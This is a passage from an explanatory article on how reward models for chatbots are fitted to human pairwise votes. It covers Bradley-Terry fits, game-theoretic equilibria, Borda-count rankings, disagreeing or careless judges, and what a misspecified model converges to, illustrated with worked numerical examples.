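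A developer who trains a chatbot on such preferences needs a different goal. Munos and co-authors proposed one based on game theory, which Raheja and Pochhi summarise. Two chatbots compete to give the answer that judges prefer. The developer seeks a chatbot that wins at least half the time against every possible opponent, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game.

Suppose answer A beats answer B 90 per cent of the time, B beats answer C 60 per cent and C beats A 70 per cent. With equal numbers of comparisons, a Bradley-Terry fit puts A first, C second and B last. But a chatbot that always gave A would lose 70 per cent of the time to one that always gave C. The equilibrium is to give A one time in seven, B two times and C four times. Against this mixture, each answer wins half the time.

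The developer gives up a ranking and must train the chatbot against an opponent whose answers keep changing. Users may also get different answers to the same question. The equilibrium guarantees only that judges would not prefer another chatbot more than half the time, so they may still not think the trained chatbot's answers are good.

### When judges want different things

Votes can contradict a single scale even when every judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose six of ten judges are experienced bakers, who prefer a short technical answer A to a step-by-step answer B, and B to a basic introduction C. The other four are beginners, who prefer B to C and C to A. If every judge votes on every pair, the pooled votes and the fitted model are:

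| | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The pooled scale puts B first, although 60 per cent of the judges like it slightly less than A. If each pair received a hundred independent votes in these proportions, the chi-square statistic would be 52, and anyone who checked the fit would easily see that it was poor.

In a balanced experiment the fit must rank items by their total wins. This gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each judge gives an item one point for every item ranked below it. Here A gets 12 points, B gets 14 and C gets 4. Siththaranjan and co-authors showed that preference learning also ranks items by Borda count when it trains on pooled votes that depend on information the model isn't given, such as who the judge is.

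Putting B first may be reasonable, because nobody ranks it last, while the beginners rank A last. But the result depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If the developer had never shown C, A would have won by 60 to 40. The game-theoretic method avoids this dependence on C. It always gives A, because A beats both other answers, so the beginners always get the answer they rank last.

With equal numbers of comparisons, maximum likelihood ranks items in the same order as the Borda count even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, but other ways of fitting the model may not. One of these is a spectral method, which estimates worths from a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) shows that, with $n$ items, a departure from the model of the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$ is enough to make the spectral ranking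 differ from the Borda ranking.

### What pairwise votes leave out

A natural remedy is a mixture model, which gives each group of judges its own scale and estimates the size of each group. Fang and colleagues call such mixtures appealing in practice but notoriously difficult to analyse.

Separate votes may not contain enough information to find the groups. Suppose half the judges rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of the judges in the second. If each judge votes on only one pair, no number of votes can distinguish the two populations. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and co-authors that, when judges differ, identifying the hidden preferences requires rankings of at least three responses. A developer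 could therefore ask each judge to rank three answers, or record which votes came from the same person. Linked votes would distinguish the two populations because only in the first does every judge who prefers A to B also prefer B to C.

Votes also don't record how much each person cares. Suppose 8 per cent of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 92 per cent value A at 0 and B at 0.02. Each person votes according to a Bradley-Terry model whose log-odds are ten times the difference in value. The small group almost always votes for A, and the large group votes for B 55 per cent of the time. B wins with 50.6 per cent of all votes, although the average value of A is 0.08, more than four times B's 0.018.

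Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang studied this kind of loss in 2025. They defined a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. Let $b$ be the multiplier that was ten in the example. They proved that the game-theoretic method has a distortion of about $b/2$ when $b$ is large, and that no method can guarantee better. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation have a distortion of at least about $b$, even without a KL penalty. With the penalty, their distortion can grow exponentially with $b$ or have no limit, depending on which pairs judges see. These worst-case results don't measure how much value a typical chatbot loses.

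### Judges who are careless

Christiano and colleagues assumed that every judge answers at random 10 per cent of the time. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* instead estimates a reliability $q_r$ between 0 and 1 for each rater $r$, together with the worths:

$$P(r \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = q_r\,\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j} + (1-q_r)\,\frac12.$$

The worths have gamma priors and the reliabilities have beta priors. The fitting procedure alternates between two steps:

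1. For each vote, calculate the probability that the rater was paying attention, given the current estimates.
2. Update the worths as in Zermelo's procedure with a gamma prior, but count each vote only in proportion to that probability. Then set each rater's reliability to the average of these probabilities over the rater's votes, adjusted for the prior.

If a rater has a reliability of 0.8 and one item in a pair should win 90 per cent of the time, a vote for that item counts as 0.72/(0.72 + 0.10) = 0.88 of a vote, and a vote for the other counts as 0.08/(0.08 + 0.10) = 0.44. No round can lower the posterior density, but the procedure may stop at a peak that is not the highest.

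The researchers tested the method on six data sets, two of judgements about language models and four about image compression. They report that its rankings were more robust than those from the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and that its uncertainty estimates were well calibrated. Mabyduck, a ranking company that employed two of the researchers, paid for the study that produced one of the data sets. Independent trials would make the results more convincing.

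For panels of AI judges, Qian and colleagues divide the difference in log-worths by a number for each judge, larger for less reliable judges. If the number is 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. Under this model, an unreliable judge makes many mistakes on close pairs but hardly any on very unequal ones. A rater who guesses a fifth of the time, by contrast, is wrong on at least a tenth of even the easiest pairs. On three standard data sets of generated text, their method ranked the texts better than averaging the judges' probabilities did. The estimated reliabilities also agreed closely with how rarely each judge produced cycles.

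Both methods estimate the reliability of a person or model largely from how well their votes fit the common scale, so careful raters with minority tastes can get low estimates. In the bread example, the best fit of the first model without priors gives the bakers a reliability of 1 and the beginners 0. It ranks the answers A, B, C and treats the beginners' votes as random, although the beginners never contradict themselves. An experimenter can distinguish carelessness from unusual taste by showing some raters the same pair twice, because careless raters will often change their answers and raters with unusual tastes will not.

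### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. If they are right, a poor fit would matter less. They propose replacing the Bradley-Terry model with a classifier that takes each response separately and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score.

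They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs covering six language models, two data sets, different numbers of votes and error rates from 5 to 38 per cent. They judged each reward model by generating 500 answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. The classifier usually did better, but the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the votes were wrong.

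The experiments cannot show what happens when judges' preferences don't fit a scale. The votes came from a reward model, with errors that followed a logistic curve, so every answer had a true score by construction. The test, keeping the best of 500 answers, also depends only on the order of the answers. Sun and colleagues chose it partly because reinforcement learning would have taken too much computation to repeat so many times.

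Reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between scores even without a KL penalty, because it maximises the average score. Suppose one chatbot always gives a middling answer, and another gives the best answer half the time and the worst answer half the time. If the worst, middling and best answers score 0, 1 and 3, the second chatbot has the higher average, 1.5 against 1. Raising the middling score to 2 keeps the answers in the same order but gives the first chatbot the higher average, 2 against 1.5.

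The classifier does change the gaps. With true worths of 9, 3 and 1 and equal numbers of comparisons, A wins 82.5 per cent of its comparisons, B 50 per cent and C 17.5 per cent. The classifier's scores are 1.55, 0 and −1.55, whereas the true log-worths, centred on zero, are 1.10, 0 and −1.10. In training with a KL penalty, stretching the scores this much has the same effect as cutting the penalty's strength by 29 per cent. A developer could correct for that by adjusting the penalty, but only if the classifier stretches every gap by the same factor, as it does here. The size of the gaps also matters when a developer subtracts a penalty for uncertainty or adds a score for helpfulness to a score for safety.

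When judges disagree, the right order is unclear. In the example with bakers and beginners, the order that agrees with the most votes is A, B, C. The classifier that Sun and colleagues propose puts B first because B has the highest share of wins, 70 per cent against 60 for A. The Bradley-Terry model also puts B first. So the classifier does not always find the order that best satisfies Sun and colleagues' own criterion.

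### What the fit recovers when the model is false

Pukdee and colleagues work out what a Bradley-Terry fit converges to if no true worths exist. Let $p_{ij}$ be the real probability that judges prefer $i$ to $j$, let $\hat p_{ij}$ be the model's probability, and let $c_{ij}$ be the share of all comparisons that are between $i$ and $j$. The average Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus

$$\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\left[p_{ij}\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{\hat p_{ij}} + (1-p_{ij})\ln\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-\hat p_{ij}}\right].$$

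The bracket is the KL divergence between the real and fitted probabilities for one pair. Fitting therefore gives the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real preferences, with more weight on pairs that judges compare more often.

The weights don't affect the answer in the long run if the model is true, because the same worths fit every pair, but they can change the ranking if the model is false. In the bakers' example, with the same judges and opinions throughout, B comes first when all three pairs are compared equally often. If the judges compare A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, A and B tie, and at any higher ratio A comes first. A developer who changes the mix of pairs, for example by actively selecting them, may change the scale as well as its precision.

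In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues compared preferences that follow the model with altered preferences whose closest Bradley-Terry scale is the same. The table gives the average error in the predicted probabilities:

| Comparisons | Model true | Model false |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The estimated scores approached the same target in both cases. But when the model was false, much of the error in the probabilities remained even with a thousand times as much data.

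They also give a sufficient condition for the model to hold: for each prompt, the winning and losing responses in the data are independent of each other. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its share of winners to its share of losers. If A makes up 60 per cent of winners and 20 per cent of losers, and B makes up 30 per cent of each, the odds of A over B are 3 to 1. The condition fails badly if people write each winner by editing the loser it appears with, so developers can check how a data set was made for signs that the model may not fit.

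A developer can make the condition hold by drawing all the winners from a strong chatbot and all the losers from a weak one. The formula then fits perfectly, but the score measures how typical a response is of the strong chatbot. A good fit therefore doesn't show that people would prefer the responses with higher scores.

A prior does not correct a false model either. Suppose each pair in the two-to-one cycle has 6,000 votes, and the experimenter adds one imaginary win each way. The Bradley-Terry posterior then puts A's chance of beating B between 0.49 and 0.51 with 95 per cent probability, although A won 4,000 of the 6,000 votes. The interval is narrow because it measures only uncertainty about the worths, assuming the model is true. She can discover the problem by simulating 6,000 votes between A and B from the posterior, because A would win about 3,000 of them instead of 4,000. With the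 same imaginary votes, the multi-binomial model would estimate A's chance of beating B at 0.67.
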